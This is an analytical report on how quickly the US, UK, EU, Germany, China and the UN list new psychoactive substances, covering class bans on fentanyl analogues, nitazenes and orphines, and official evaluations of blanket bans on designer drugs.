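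Temporary scheduling also moves some of the delay to a later stage. In February 2018 the DEA used it for a whole class, covering every unlisted relative of the opioid fentanyl that had any of five structural changes. The order was to last two years, and Congress extended it to May 2021, but by March 2021 HHS had not finished the eight-factor assessment of the class. It had examined 15 of the substances and found that all of them had a high potential for abuse. Thousands more might fit the definition, though chemists may never have made many of them. Congress extended the order several more times and made the listing permanent by statute in July 2025, more than seven years after the DEA issued the order. The substances stayed illegal throughout, so the delay affected only their assessment. It burdened researchers who wanted to study them and anyone charged over a compound that might prove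 harmless.

Britain has had a comparable power since November 2011. The Home Secretary can issue a temporary class drug order after consulting the ACMD. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 12 months, provided both houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days. Making, importing and selling the drug become crimes, but possessing it for personal use does not, which limits the damage if the order is a mistake.

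Ministers first used the power against methoxetamine, which sellers promoted as a safer substitute for the anaesthetic ketamine. British authorities reported the drug to the EU's monitoring system in November 2010. The ACMD gave its advice in March 2012, the ban began on 5 April, and permanent control followed in February 2013. The ban came within weeks of the advice but 17 months after the first report, partly because the power did not exist for the first year of that period. The UN listed methoxetamine in March 2016.

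### How Europe finds new drugs

That monitoring system, the EU Early Warning System, dates from 1997 and depends mainly on laboratories. When chemists working for the police, customs or a hospital find a substance that matches nothing in their reference library, they determine its structure and report it to a national contact point, which sends the data to the EU's drugs agency in Lisbon, the EUDA. The agency checks whether the substance is new to Europe and circulates the analysis so that laboratories in other countries can recognise the substance. It then collects reports of seizures, poisonings and deaths.

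EUDA (2026) counted 50 new psychoactive substances (NPS) that countries reported for the first time in 2025, about one a week, which brought the number under monitoring to 1,050. The annual figure is about half the 2014 peak of 101, but it counts only discoveries, so it misses substances that no laboratory tests for. The total of 1,050 has been growing since 1997 and includes many substances that hardly anyone sells any more, as well as others that the UN or national governments listed long ago, so it is not a count of substances still waiting to be listed.

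The yearly figure is more useful for judging procedures. With 50 new substances appearing each year, listing each one separately would leave more than 300 waiting at any time if each took as long as JWH-018 did at the UN. No government tries to list them all, so the system's main use is to identify the few that are hurting people.

If a substance looks dangerous, the EU can ban it in all member states. Its drugs agency has five weeks to prepare an initial report. If the Commission then asks for a risk assessment, a scientific committee has six more weeks. The Commission proposes control through a legal act, which the Parliament and the member states can block. Once the act is in force, national governments have up to six months to apply it. The procedure can easily take a year, although a country may ban the substance earlier under its own law.

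The orphines, a family of synthetic opioids, are going through this process now. Laboratories have identified nine new ones in Europe since 2024, and two of them, cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, are under EU investigation. Countries reported 18 deaths linked to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. These dates don't show how many deaths an earlier listing would have prevented, because some of the people who died might have taken another opioid if orphines had been illegal everywhere. EUDA suggests that China's ban on the nitazenes, another opioid family, in July 2025 may be pushing the market towards alternatives. To find out whether an earlier listing saves lives, researchers would need to compare places or periods with and without one.

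### Novichok agents

The slowest listing was that of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. One of those scientists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention still did not add the agents to the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Some governments feared that publishing the structures in an official list would help anyone who wanted to make the agents. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Members agreed in November 2019 to list the family, the first change to the schedules, and the entries took effect in June 2020. The attack was already illegal under the convention's general purpose criterion,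 which treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. Listing therefore added only the requirements for declaration and inspection. Earlier listing might have made secret stocks harder to keep, but the attackers had already ignored the broader prohibition.

### The delays side by side

These records only partly support the expectation that more decision steps mean a longer lag. Germany's single ministry was far quicker with JWH-018 than the UN's two bodies, but the DEA, which can also act almost alone, took more than two years. In the American, UN and EU cases where the time before and after the start of the formal procedure can be separated, most of it passed before the procedure began, while officials gathered evidence, waited for a committee to take up the case or tried to reach agreement. Shortening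 the procedure would have cut weeks or months from delays that lasted years. By contrast, the routine copying of Wassenaar decisions into national law takes 10 to 12 months, nearly all of it for administration, because the political choice has already been made.

| What governments listed or changed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar decisions of 2022, in US law | Plenary, December 2022 | October 2023 | 10 months |
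| Wassenaar decisions of 2024, in EU law | New list, December 2024 | November 2025 | 11 months |
| Wassenaar decisions of 2025, in UK law | Plenary, December 2025 | December 2026 (expected) | 12 months |
| Items Russia blocked, in EU law | White paper, January 2024 | November 2025 | 22 months |
| Intrusion software, corrected Wassenaar wording | Original entry, December 2013 | December 2017 | 4 years |
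| Intrusion software, in US law | Original entry, December 2013 | March 2022 | 8 years 3 months |
| JWH-018, Germany | Identification, December 2008 | January 2009 | 1 month |
| JWH-018, UK | Identification, December 2008 | December 2009 | 1 year |
| JWH-018, US temporary order | Identification, December 2008 | March 2011 | 2 years 3 months |
| JWH-018, UN vote | Identification, December 2008 | March 2015 | 6 years 3 months |
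| Methoxetamine, UK temporary order | First report, November 2010 | April 2012 | 17 months |
| Methoxetamine, UN vote | First report, November 2010 | March 2016 | 5 years 4 months |
| Fentanyl relatives, permanent US listing | Temporary order, February 2018 | July 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| Novichok agents, treaty schedules | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | June 2020 | 2 years 3 months |

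## Before-and-after data on drugs banned by chemical class

Between 2015 and early 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed 17 relatives of fentanyl by name in eight temporary orders. According to the agency, after each listing manufacturers abroad changed another part of the molecule, and dealers sold the new version in the United States as "noncontrolled". In February 2018 the DEA banned the whole chemical class. China banned the class in 2019, using its own definition, and later banned two other drug families by class. Laboratories counted these drugs before and after each ban, so their figures can help test whether banning a class reduces the number of variants and whether suppliers then move to drugs outside the class.

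### What the fentanyl definition covers

Fentanyl has a ring of six atoms at its centre. A two-carbon tail on one side of this ring ends in a second ring. A nitrogen atom on the opposite side holds a third ring and a three-carbon chain. The American definition covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes to these parts. The DEA based it on a British definition from 1986, and the U.S. Congress made it permanent with the *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025).

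| Part of the molecule | Change that brings a substance under control |
|---|---|
| Ring at the end of the tail | Replacing it with any other single ring |
| Tail | Adding one of eight kinds of small group, such as a fluorine atom |
| Central ring | Adding one of ten kinds of small group |
| Ring on the nitrogen atom | Replacing it with any other single ring of the stable type that chemists call aromatic |
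| Three-carbon chain | Replacing it with another group that attaches through the same kind of carbon–oxygen unit |

Acryl fentanyl, for example, differs from fentanyl only in the three-carbon chain, which has two fewer hydrogen atoms. Chemists have described more than 1,400 fentanyl analogues in the scientific literature, but the UN has received reports of only a little over 80 on the drug market, according to *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*. The act lets the Attorney General publish a list of names, but an unlisted substance is still illegal if its structure fits the banned class.

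Some close relatives of fentanyl fall outside the class. Removing one carbon atom from the tail produces benzylfentanyl, but this is not one of the five changes. The DEA deliberately left it out. The agency had listed benzylfentanyl in 1985 because it resembled fentanyl, then removed it a year later after finding no evidence of any potential for abuse.

Benzylfentanyl shows that a similar structure does not guarantee a similar effect, so a definition based on structure alone can cover too much. According to GAO, by 2021 the DEA had listed by name 31 analogues that would otherwise have met the class definition. Five of them, or 16 per cent, had medical uses, including remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. The share may be much lower among untested substances, because drug companies or dealers had already taken an interest in the named ones. But if the class ban had come before remifentanil,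 the drug would have started out in Schedule I, where research is harder.

The HALT Fentanyl Act makes some of this research easier. A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II registration can begin work on another substance 30 days after notifying the government, if the project has certain federal backing. But the act has no fast route for removing a substance that turns out to be harmless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). A government working group had recommended one in 2019.

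Mistakes can also harm defendants. Dealing in 100 grams of a mixture containing even a trace of a fentanyl analogue carries a minimum of ten years in prison, while the threshold for fentanyl itself is 400 grams. Civil rights groups told GAO that since 2018 prosecutors had charged at least three people with Schedule I offences over benzylfentanyl, which was not in Schedule I.

### The American laboratory counts

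The main American figures come from a DEA database of drugs that police seized or bought undercover and forensic laboratories identified. In 2016 and 2017, laboratories reported 7,058 finds of fentanyl analogues that the government had not listed by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89 per cent.

Most of this fall came from a change in what the category included. Shortly before the class ban, the DEA listed 11 analogues by name, so reports of them no longer counted in the category. Laboratories still found them 2,633 times in 2018 and 2,432 times in 2019. Adding these reports back gives 5,852 for the two later years, only 17 per cent below the earlier total. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, including those already listed, rose 54 per cent, from 28,464 to 43,967.

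GAO puts the larger figures in a footnote because the class ban applied only to analogues without their own listing. That choice is fair for judging whether traffickers stopped inventing new analogues, but the larger figures are needed to judge whether dangerous drugs became rarer.

The count of new analogues is better evidence for the ban. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the ban and 12 in the 30 months after it, so the rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The later analogues also spread less. Laboratories reported acryl fentanyl alone 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 analogues that appeared after the ban. The 11 named listings do not distort this comparison, because those analogues were not new.

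The DEA's explanation is that a trafficker gains nothing by inventing a variant that is illegal from the start, and might as well sell fentanyl or an analogue that customers already know. The 11 named analogues fit this account, since laboratories found them almost as often in 2019 as in 2018 even though they had lost any legal advantage.

GAO did not try to establish the cause, because it had only two years of data and much else had changed, including prices, detection methods, police priorities and Chinese law. The DEA replied that the class ban, the named listings and foreign controls had very probably all contributed, but that the class ban was the main reason fewer new analogues were appearing. The Justice Department complained that GAO had given too little weight to evidence from law enforcement, while federal public defenders thought it had given too much.

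The DEA may be right, but the total of 12 is not enough to tell. China's class ban took effect on 1 May 2019, almost exactly halfway through the 30 months. If most of the 12 had appeared before that date and hardly any after it, China's ban would look more important than the American one. Traffickers may also have been moving to ordinary fentanyl for commercial reasons. Deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its analogues fell, and either the American ban or the fact that fentanyl was cheap and plentiful could explain this.

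### Fentanyl shipments from China

Customs data raise a similar problem about China's ban. American officers at ports of entry made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China in the 2018 fiscal year, and only ten in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. American officials told GAO that criminal groups were importing ingredients and making more of the fentanyl in Mexico.

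The decline in Chinese shipments also began too early for the ban to explain all of it. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that seizures of fentanyl sent directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to under 200 grams in 2019. The 2019 figure includes the four months before the ban, so nearly all of the fall must have happened before it took effect. Manufacturers may have stopped early because they expected the ban, or better inspections at American ports may have driven them to other routes.

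Production could also move to countries without a class ban. *Combating illicit fentanyl* raises this concern about India, where chemists could legally make many fentanyl ingredients and turn them into many analogues.

### Deaths in Britain and bans in China

Britain offers a better view of what happens when a country that buys a drug bans it before the country that makes it does. There is little evidence that anyone makes new psychoactive substances in Britain, and China has long been a main source. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026), a King's College London study, examined drug-related deaths between 2007 and 2022 and compared the drugs toxicologists found in the bodies with the dates on which Britain, China and the UN controlled each one. The deaths came from a register to which more than 85 per cent of coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report.

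Britain had usually acted first, but detections tended to fall only after China acted. Every new opioid that China controlled in 2017, 2019 or 2021 had already been illegal in Britain for several years, and detections of each group fell after China controlled it. Britain had had a class definition of fentanyls since 1986, but detections of new opioids, mostly fentanyl analogues, did not peak until 2017, when there were 82.

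The clearest case is synthetic cannabinoids, which include JWH-018. Toxicologists found 30 different ones over the whole period. Detections reached 87 in 2018 and 112 in 2021, despite Britain's 2016 ban on nearly all psychoactive substances. In May 2021 China introduced a generic definition that covered many families of synthetic cannabinoids. In 2022 there were 14 detections, from 12 deaths. Delayed coroners' reports are unlikely to explain the fall, because opioid and stimulant deaths in the same register were still rising.

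Other drugs followed the pattern less neatly:

- Four fentanyl analogues that China controlled in 2015 kept appearing in British deaths and did not disappear until 2021. The King's College researchers suggest weak early enforcement, production outside China or British stockpiles, but have no direct evidence for any of these.
- Detections of 4-methylethcathinone, a stimulant, dropped from 2013, although China controlled it only in 2016. Another stimulant, 3-FPM, declined from 2015, six years before China's control.
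- Among the first synthetic cannabinoids that China controlled, in 2015, 11 had turned up in British deaths. Britain's main drugs law already covered only two of them, so in this case China was often ahead.

The data on stimulants are the hardest to interpret. Detections of new stimulants peaked at 114 in 2015 and then averaged about 40 a year. China controlled 116 substances in October 2015. Thirty of them had appeared in British deaths, and 22 of those 30 were already illegal in Britain. Britain's broad ban followed seven months later, and yearly totals cannot separate the effects of two measures so close together. The study is therefore descriptive and contains no statistical tests.

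The data are also uncertain because laboratories find only the substances they look for, and coroners do not always ask for a full search. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* argues that laboratories must already have been testing for any drug that later disappears from the records. This argument works well for a single drug but less well for a whole family, since suppliers could have moved to new cannabinoids that the laboratories could not yet recognise. Such a move might explain some of the fall from 112 to 14.

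Even so, the British data fit the expectation that control works better at a bottleneck in supply than at the point of sale. The Mexican seizures show that this advantage can disappear once producers in another country learn to make the drug.

New substances were also a small part of Britain's drug problem. They made up 1 per cent of opioid detections from 2013 to 2022, and 6 per cent of stimulant detections over the whole study. Deaths in which toxicologists found any opioid averaged 560 a year up to 2017 and reached 1,458 in 2022. Deaths in which they found a stimulant averaged 436 a year up to 2012 and later reached 1,581, largely because of cocaine.

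The researchers think some users returned to cocaine when newer stimulants became harder to get. If so, the bans may have moved people to a more dangerous drug. But cocaine production in South America has also reached a record high, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), so cocaine deaths might have risen anyway.

### From fentanyls to nitazenes

Under a class ban, suppliers can still look for drugs with the same effect but a different structure, such as the nitazenes. These act on the same brain receptor as fentanyl, but no definition based on fentanyl's structure covers them. A Swiss company developed them as painkillers in the late 1950s and abandoned them because they were too potent.

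A Canadian laboratory found isotonitazene, a nitazene, in a toxicology sample in March 2019, before China had announced the ban on fentanyls that it imposed that May, according to Scully, Castle and colleagues (2026) in *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*. This does not quite fit the account given by the Colombo Plan, an intergovernmental organisation based in Asia, in *Emergence of orphine class of synthetic opioids*, that China's manufacturers switched to nitazenes immediately after the ban. Manufacturers could have been preparing for a ban they expected, or responding to the American ban of 2018. Nitazenes could also have reached the market for unrelated reasons and spread faster once fentanyl analogues became riskier to make.

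Listing individual nitazenes by name had the same result as before. The United States listed isotonitazene in August 2020, and its use fell sharply. From that November, doctors and coroners saw dozens of poisonings with a close relative, metonitazene. By 2023, nitazenes made up 43 per cent of the new synthetic opioids laboratories detected worldwide. Britain adopted a generic definition of nitazenes in January 2025 and China followed on 1 July, according to UNODC (2025), the UN's drugs and crime office. By then the office had recorded its 30th nitazene.

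The British definition was difficult to get right. The government's drug advisers proposed one in July 2022, and a series of later addenda recommended controls on further variants and adjusted the definition's scope (ACMD, 2026).

A shortage of heroin is a rival explanation for the spread of nitazenes. Afghanistan banned opium growing in 2022, and nitazenes became widespread in Britain the following year. The ban could well explain why British dealers wanted more nitazenes, but it cannot explain why chemists chose them, because isotonitazene had first appeared three years before the ban. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* mentions both the heroin shortage and the controls on fentanyl analogues, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each contributed.

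In the Australian state of Victoria, deaths involving nitazenes had nearly stopped a year before China's nitazene ban. Scully and colleagues found 23 such deaths between 2021 and 2025. Seven were in the first half of 2024, none in the second half, two in early 2025 and none in the rest of that year. Comparing only the first half of 2024 with the second half of 2025 would show a fall from seven to zero and overstate the ban's effect.

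The Victorian laboratory also kept adding nitazenes to its tests. It added methylenedioxynitazene in September 2025 and only then found it in the blood of someone who had died between April and June 2024. A drug's first recorded appearance can therefore come more than a year after it arrived. *Nitazene Changes*, an American project that tracks the effect of China's ban, warns that its latest monthly counts may look artificially low. It also receives far more samples from some states than from others.

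### From nitazenes to orphines

The orphines, the opioid family now under investigation in the EU, differ in structure from both fentanyls and nitazenes, and they were a predictable replacement. In 2022 the British advisers recommended considering a generic definition if variants of brorphine, the first orphine to spread as a street drug, began to appear. In TalkingDrugs' *Will China's nitazenes ban work*, the opioid researcher Marthe Vandeputte also named orphines as a possible next class.

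Cychlorphine, the most common of the new orphines, was detected about a year before China banned the nitazenes, so the ban cannot have caused its appearance. Swedish police seized it in August 2024, and it may have been on sale in Europe since June, according to EUDA's *Cychlorphine* (2026). An American forensic centre also first detected it in mid-2024.

However, the ban may have helped cychlorphine spread. EUDA counted 31 deaths in which laboratories confirmed the drug: one in August 2024, none in the next 11 months, 16 between August and December 2025, and 14 in the first three months of 2026. Seizures rose from 18 in 2024 to 142 in 2025, with another 68 by the end of March 2026.

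Tests of used syringes from Latvia do not depend on police activity or on which deaths coroners investigate. Laboratories found cychlorphine in 10 of 181 syringes (6 per cent) from November and December 2024, and in 111 of 200 (56 per cent) from the same months of 2025. They could already recognise the drug in 2024, so better detection is unlikely to explain the rise. But the two samples are a year apart, so the increase might have begun before July.

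Cychlorphine spread in other countries at about the same time. CFSRE (2026), the American forensic centre, has seen it more often in fatal overdoses since mid-2025. DAN 24/7's *Orphines or 'brorphine like drugs'*, from a Welsh drugs helpline, reports 11 linked deaths in London and the South East of England in late 2025. A simultaneous rise in places so far apart suggests a change in international supply. Within the EU, though, the problem is very concentrated. Estonia and Latvia made 215 of the 228 European seizures, and 24 of the 31 deaths were in Estonia, so local dealers and buyers must matter too.

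TalkingDrugs' *Orphines a rising group of synthetic opioids* argues that there is no single cause and points to both the shortage of Afghan heroin and Chinese controls. The shortage may explain why people were buying synthetic opioids at all. It explains less well why one synthetic opioid began to replace another in late 2025, because the opium ban was already three years old. EUDA's *Initial report on spirochlorphine* (2026) calls China's ban only a possible part of the cause, which seems about right. The Colombo Plan's version, in which one ban directly produces the next drug, does not account for the year in which cychlorphine was on sale before the ban.

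The replacement may be more dangerous than the drugs it replaces. In laboratory tests reported by CFSRE, cychlorphine was about ten times as potent as fentanyl. Test strips for fentanyl or nitazenes do not detect orphines, according to UNODC, so a drug user who tests a powder may wrongly conclude that it contains no strong synthetic opioid.

A definition based on effect could cover all three families at once. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2019 bill that would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists", drugs that activate the main opioid receptor, in Schedule I. This group includes morphine, so such a law needs exceptions for medicines. People would also be unsure whether the law covered a new molecule until someone had tested it. The DEA chose a definition based on structure to avoid that uncertainty, whereas HHS officials thought that including a drug's effect in the definition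 would catch fewer harmless substances.

### How much the timing can prove

These comparisons can mislead, mainly because many new drugs rise and fall within a few years anyway, and governments tend to ban them when the harm is greatest. Suppose that, without any ban, a drug would appear in 10 deaths in its first year, then 40, 80, 40 and 10. A government that waits for evidence and bans it at the end of the third year will see deaths halve the next year, even if the ban does nothing. The two stimulants that faded in Britain years before China controlled them show that such declines happen without a Chinese ban.

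Class bans are less vulnerable to this mistake because they cover old, current and future variants on the same day. The fall in British cannabinoid detections could be a coincidence only if several different compounds happened to fade together just after a record year. That seems unlikely, though the fall is a single event in one country. The repeated falls in opioids after China's controls add some support. Together, the cannabinoid and opioid falls make a reasonably strong case that controls in China reduced the supply of particular drug families to Britain.

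The evidence that bans push suppliers into a new chemical family is weaker, because both nitazenes and cychlorphine were on the market before the bans that supposedly made suppliers switch to them. Suppliers may try out many drugs in small quantities and expand production of one when a ban removes its main competitor. This would explain both the early finds and the later surge. To test it, researchers would need monthly figures from laboratories that tested for the same drugs throughout, in several countries, some that buy mainly from China and some that do not.

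The effect of class bans on deaths is even harder to measure. American reports of fentanyl analogues and British opioid deaths both rose after the bans, but both might have risen faster without the bans. A proper estimate would have to count deaths from all opioids, because a ban may shift use from some opioids to others.

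## Evaluations of national generic and blanket bans on designer drugs

Each class ban on opioids covered one chemical family and left suppliers free to try another. In 2016 Britain tried to close all such gaps at once by banning nearly every psychoactive substance, and Germany banned whole chemical families in a single law. Official evaluations of both laws found clear effects on shops, but their findings on use, deaths and new drugs were much less consistent.

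### The British and German laws

Britain first controlled drugs by name. Rychert (2017), in *A critical analysis of New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013*, dates Britain's first generic definition to 1964. Ministers later wrote one for the fentanyls, and from December 2009 they added definitions for synthetic cannabinoids and then for the cathinones. By December 2016 they needed another for a third generation of synthetic cannabinoids.

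The Psychoactive Substances Act took effect on 26 May 2016. It bans making, importing or supplying psychoactive substances for human consumption, with exemptions for substances such as alcohol and caffeine. The maximum sentence is seven years. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

The act supplements the older list. When ministers decide a new drug is harmful enough, they move it to the list, where possession is a crime everywhere and the penalties are higher. In June 2017 they listed 29 drugs, including the opioid U-47,700 and the sedative etizolam. The blanket ban therefore covers a drug from its first day on sale, while officials collect the evidence for a listing.

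This arrangement made temporary scheduling less attractive. In December 2016 the ACMD recommended temporary orders for U-47,700, etizolam and similar sedatives. The minister refused, because a temporary order would have taken the drugs out of the act and ended the offence of possessing them in prison.

Germany controlled about 90 new substances between 2007 and 2015 by repeatedly amending its narcotics law, according to Neicun, Roman-Urrestarazu and Czabanowska (2022) in *Legal responses to novel psychoactive substances implemented by ten European countries*. Its New Psychoactive Substances Act (NpSG) of November 2016 instead defines chemical families. The act first covered two families, the synthetic cannabinoids and the relatives of phenethylamine, which include the cathinones. An order of July 2019 added three more, among them the benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives. Van Amsterdam,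 Burgess and van den Brink (2023) count seven in *Legal Approaches to New Psychoactive Substances*. A drug outside these families would stay legal until the government noticed it and acted, so the law still lags behind new families, though not behind each new molecule in a family it already covers.

### How the evaluations worked

The British act required a review after 30 months. In the *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), Home Office researchers compared police returns, surveys, hospital figures and death records from before and after the ban. The ban took effect across the whole country on the same day, so they could not compare regions with and without it. They acknowledged that they could not prove the act caused the changes they found.

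The Institute for Therapy Research in Munich evaluated the German law in 2019. Its evaluation was less detailed than the British one and focused on surveys of use, poisonings, forensic psychiatry and recorded offences. In a separate study, Kühnl and colleagues (2022) interviewed users about the law.

A before-and-after comparison can be convincing when a change is sudden and follows directly from what the law requires. If hundreds of shops drop a product in the month it becomes illegal, we can attribute that to the ban without a control group. Changes in deaths are much harder to attribute to a ban, because deaths also depend on the heroin supply, doctors' prescribing and the quality of treatment. Interviews can show why people changed dealer or drug, but they can't measure how many did.

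### Shops and websites

Six months after the British ban, 44 of the 46 police forces had reported on local retailers. They counted 31 "head shops" (sellers of drug paraphernalia) that had closed and 332 retailers that no longer sold new psychoactive substances. The police made little use of the act's warning notices, because few shops were still selling openly.

The act was not the only reason shops stopped selling these drugs. Scottish officials had almost ended the retail trade in October 2015, and in Northern Ireland the police and Belfast's council had stopped it under consumer protection rules before the act began. Both cases suggest that determined enforcement of ordinary trading law could end shop sales. Elsewhere, many owners closed because they knew the ban was coming. In one English officer's area, 14 of the 24 shops had shut before the police could deliver a warning letter.

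The ban had a similar effect on websites. The National Crime Agency knew of 104 British sites selling these drugs on the open internet. When the ban took effect, 68 closed or dropped the products and 17 said they were moving to other EU countries. The other 19 continued selling them, but only three were still active in August 2017. Foreign sellers were less affected. A study of one synthetic cannabinoid found 47 sites offering it to British buyers in March 2016 and 38 in June. Among sites that claimed to be in Britain, the number fell from 14 to two.

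Much of the remaining trade went to street dealers. In Manchester, they appeared almost immediately, often close to the former shops. Crew, a Scottish drugs charity, reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoid mixture had risen from £7 to £12 over three years, and a gram of stimulant from £10 to £30.

The national crime survey is unreliable evidence of the same shift because the wording of its question about purchases changed. The share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25 per cent in 2015/16 to 13 per cent in 2016/17. However, the earlier question covered only new psychoactive substances, and the later one added nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which about six times as many people used. Most of the later answers may therefore be about nitrous oxide.

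In Germany, street dealers' share of sales rose from 15 per cent in 2016 to 72 per cent in 2019, according to the Munich evaluation. In a separate survey of 663 users, 61 per cent bought online and only 6 per cent from head shops. The surveys differ on where the trade went, probably because they reached different users, but both suggest that few people still bought in shops.

### New variants

One of the British act's stated aims was to end the "cat and mouse" contest between chemists and legislators. A government testing programme found eight substances new to Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before and twice as many as in 2014/15. These counts are too small to show a trend, and the programme had stopped buying samples from shops and websites. But they show that new drugs kept arriving even though the act already covered them.

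However, fewer different drugs were in circulation. A Welsh service that tests samples from the public identified 128 new psychoactive substances in the year before the ban and 73 in the year after. The number of synthetic cannabinoids fell from 46 to 12. The number of samples fell by only 16 per cent, so reduced testing cannot explain much of the decline. Chinese controls and the December 2016 listing of third-generation cannabinoids may have contributed. Across Europe, first reports of new substances fell from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, although most countries had no blanket ban.

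The Home Office suggests two reasons why chemists kept inventing drugs. Manufacturers sell worldwide, so a new molecule that is illegal in Britain may still be legal elsewhere. British dealers also still received lighter sentences for unlisted drugs than for listed ones. In England and Wales in 2017, the average prison term for possessing an unlisted drug with intent to supply was 10 months. For supply offences involving listed drugs, the average ranged from 15 months for the lowest class to 45 months for the highest. A blanket ban removes the incentive to redesign drugs only if its penalties match those for listed drugs.

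Under the German law, suppliers could also keep selling legally by switching to substances outside the families it defined. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that users reported new substances that got around the law. Some users cut back in response, while others took up riskier habits.

### How many people used the drugs

| Group and measure | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, ages 16–59, use in the past year | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
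| England and Wales, ages 16–24, use in the past year | 2.6% (2015/16) | 1.2% (2016/17) |
| Scotland, adults | 0.39% (2014/15) | 0.26% (2019/20) |
| Germany, ages 18–64, use in the past year | 0.9% (2015) | 0.9% (2018) |
| Germany, ages 12–25 | 0.0% (2015) | 0.3–1.5% (2019) |

The fall in England and Wales, from 244,000 users to 143,000, is too large to be due to sampling error, as the margins of error do not overlap. The fall also lasted, with use among young adults at 0.9 per cent in 2021/22.

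Nearly all of the fall in reported use was among people who had admitted taking other illegal drugs, whose use dropped from 7.7 to 4.2 per cent. They had little reason to hide their use of the newly banned drugs, so the fall probably wasn't mainly due to people becoming less willing to admit use after the ban. The ban seems to have worked more by raising prices and making the drugs harder to find than by persuading people to obey the law.

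The survey had only covered these drugs since 2014/15, so it cannot show whether use was already in long-term decline. It also found no such effect for nitrous oxide, which the act covered too. About 2.3 per cent of adults used the gas in both 2013/14 and 2017/18. Among English schoolchildren aged 11 to 15, use of new psychoactive substances did not change significantly between 2014 and 2016.

The table is not good evidence that Britain's wider ban worked better than Germany's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues decline to make that comparison because the two countries differ in their populations and drug habits. The German surveys were also three years apart, so they could have missed a rise in use before the ban and a fall after it.

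### Prisoners, homeless people and deaths

Household surveys miss the people who use these drugs most heavily. In Scottish prisons, the share of inmates who said they had used new psychoactive substances inside rose from 11 per cent in 2015 to 18 per cent in 2017. Over the same period, fewer new prisoners had used the drugs before they arrived, and overall drug use inside fell. The rise occurred even though prison is the only place where the act punishes possession.

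Some of the other prison evidence is weaker than it looks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that positive drug tests in English and Welsh prisons rose from 9.3 to 21.3 per cent in a year. The rise mostly reflects a change in what was counted, since only the second figure included new psychoactive substances. Their summary table also lists an increase among German prisoners, although they report in the text that positive tests for synthetic cannabinoids fell from 48 per cent in 2015/16 to 30 per cent in 2017–18, before rising to 35 per cent in 2018.

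The evidence on homeless users is mixed. In a small study in Exeter, the share who took the drugs regularly fell from 61 to 25 per cent in the first nine months or so of the ban. In another survey, drug workers in about half the areas saw no change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues infer that problem use among the homeless grew, because the proportion of patients with housing problems rose from 32 per cent in 2015/16 to 42 per cent in 2021/22. However, the total number of patients fell from 2,042 to 1,186 over those years. The number with housing problems also fell, from roughly 650 to 500, but more slowly than the number of other patients, so their share rose.

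Poisonings declined by some measures. Health workers made 669 calls about these drugs to the national poisons service in the year to May 2015, 464 in the next year and 143 in the first year of the ban. The decline started before the ban, perhaps because shops were already closing, and some staff may have stopped calling once they knew the drugs better. Hospitals in Edinburgh and London found no significant change in the number of cases. In London, cases involving cathinones fell from 10 a month to 4, but those involving synthetic cannabinoids rose from 7 to 15.

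In the first year of the ban, deaths involving drugs covered by the act fell from 42 to 30 in England and Wales but rose from 125 to 304 in Scotland. Neither change is strong evidence of the act's effect. The numbers for England and Wales are small, and a broader official count there halved in 2017 but was more than double its pre-ban level by 2021. In Scotland, deaths had already nearly tripled in the year before the ban.

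Most of the Scottish rise came from etizolam, usually taken with heroin or methadone. Doctors had been prescribing fewer sedatives, which may have led patients to use street versions. Etizolam was on the ordinary drug list after June 2017, so later deaths from it are at least as much a failure of named listing as of the blanket ban. The King's College study is better evidence that the act did little for heavy users, because it found that British deaths from synthetic cannabinoids dropped only after China controlled them.

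German deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 76 in 2016 to 28 in 2017 and 19 in 2018. Some of the fall would probably have happened without a new law, because deaths in 2016 were exceptionally high, at almost twice the 2015 number.

### Return to older drugs

A fall in the use of new drugs would not improve people's health if those who stopped buying them went back to heroin or cocaine. Drug workers and users in several British studies described people switching back in this way. Some young people said they had returned to cannabis because the new drugs were no longer cheaper or easier to get.

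Surveys can hardly detect a shift from new substances to other drugs. If all of the roughly 100,000 people who stopped using new substances in England and Wales had switched to cannabis, and none had used it before, cannabis use would have risen from 6.6 per cent of adults to about 6.9 per cent. But most of them already took other drugs, so a survey that counts users would have recorded no change even if they had doubled their intake.

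Cocaine use among young adults rose from 4.4 per cent in 2015/16 to 6.2 per cent in 2018/19. But use of the most dangerous class of drugs had been growing for years, and the 2017/18 increase occurred in most age groups, while the fall in use of new substances was concentrated among young people. A wastewater study found more cocaine and ketamine after the ban. The study could not show that people had switched from drugs covered by the act, because the only new drug it measured was mephedrone, which had been illegal since 2010.

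### Ten European countries

Neicun and colleagues compared national laws across Europe between 2008 and 2019, counting Scotland separately from England and Wales. They chose places that published figures on use, poisonings and deaths, and sorted their laws by type. They concluded that no type had worked especially well, that listing drugs by name seemed the most effective at preventing use, at least in the short term, and that poisonings or deaths had generally risen regardless of the type of law.

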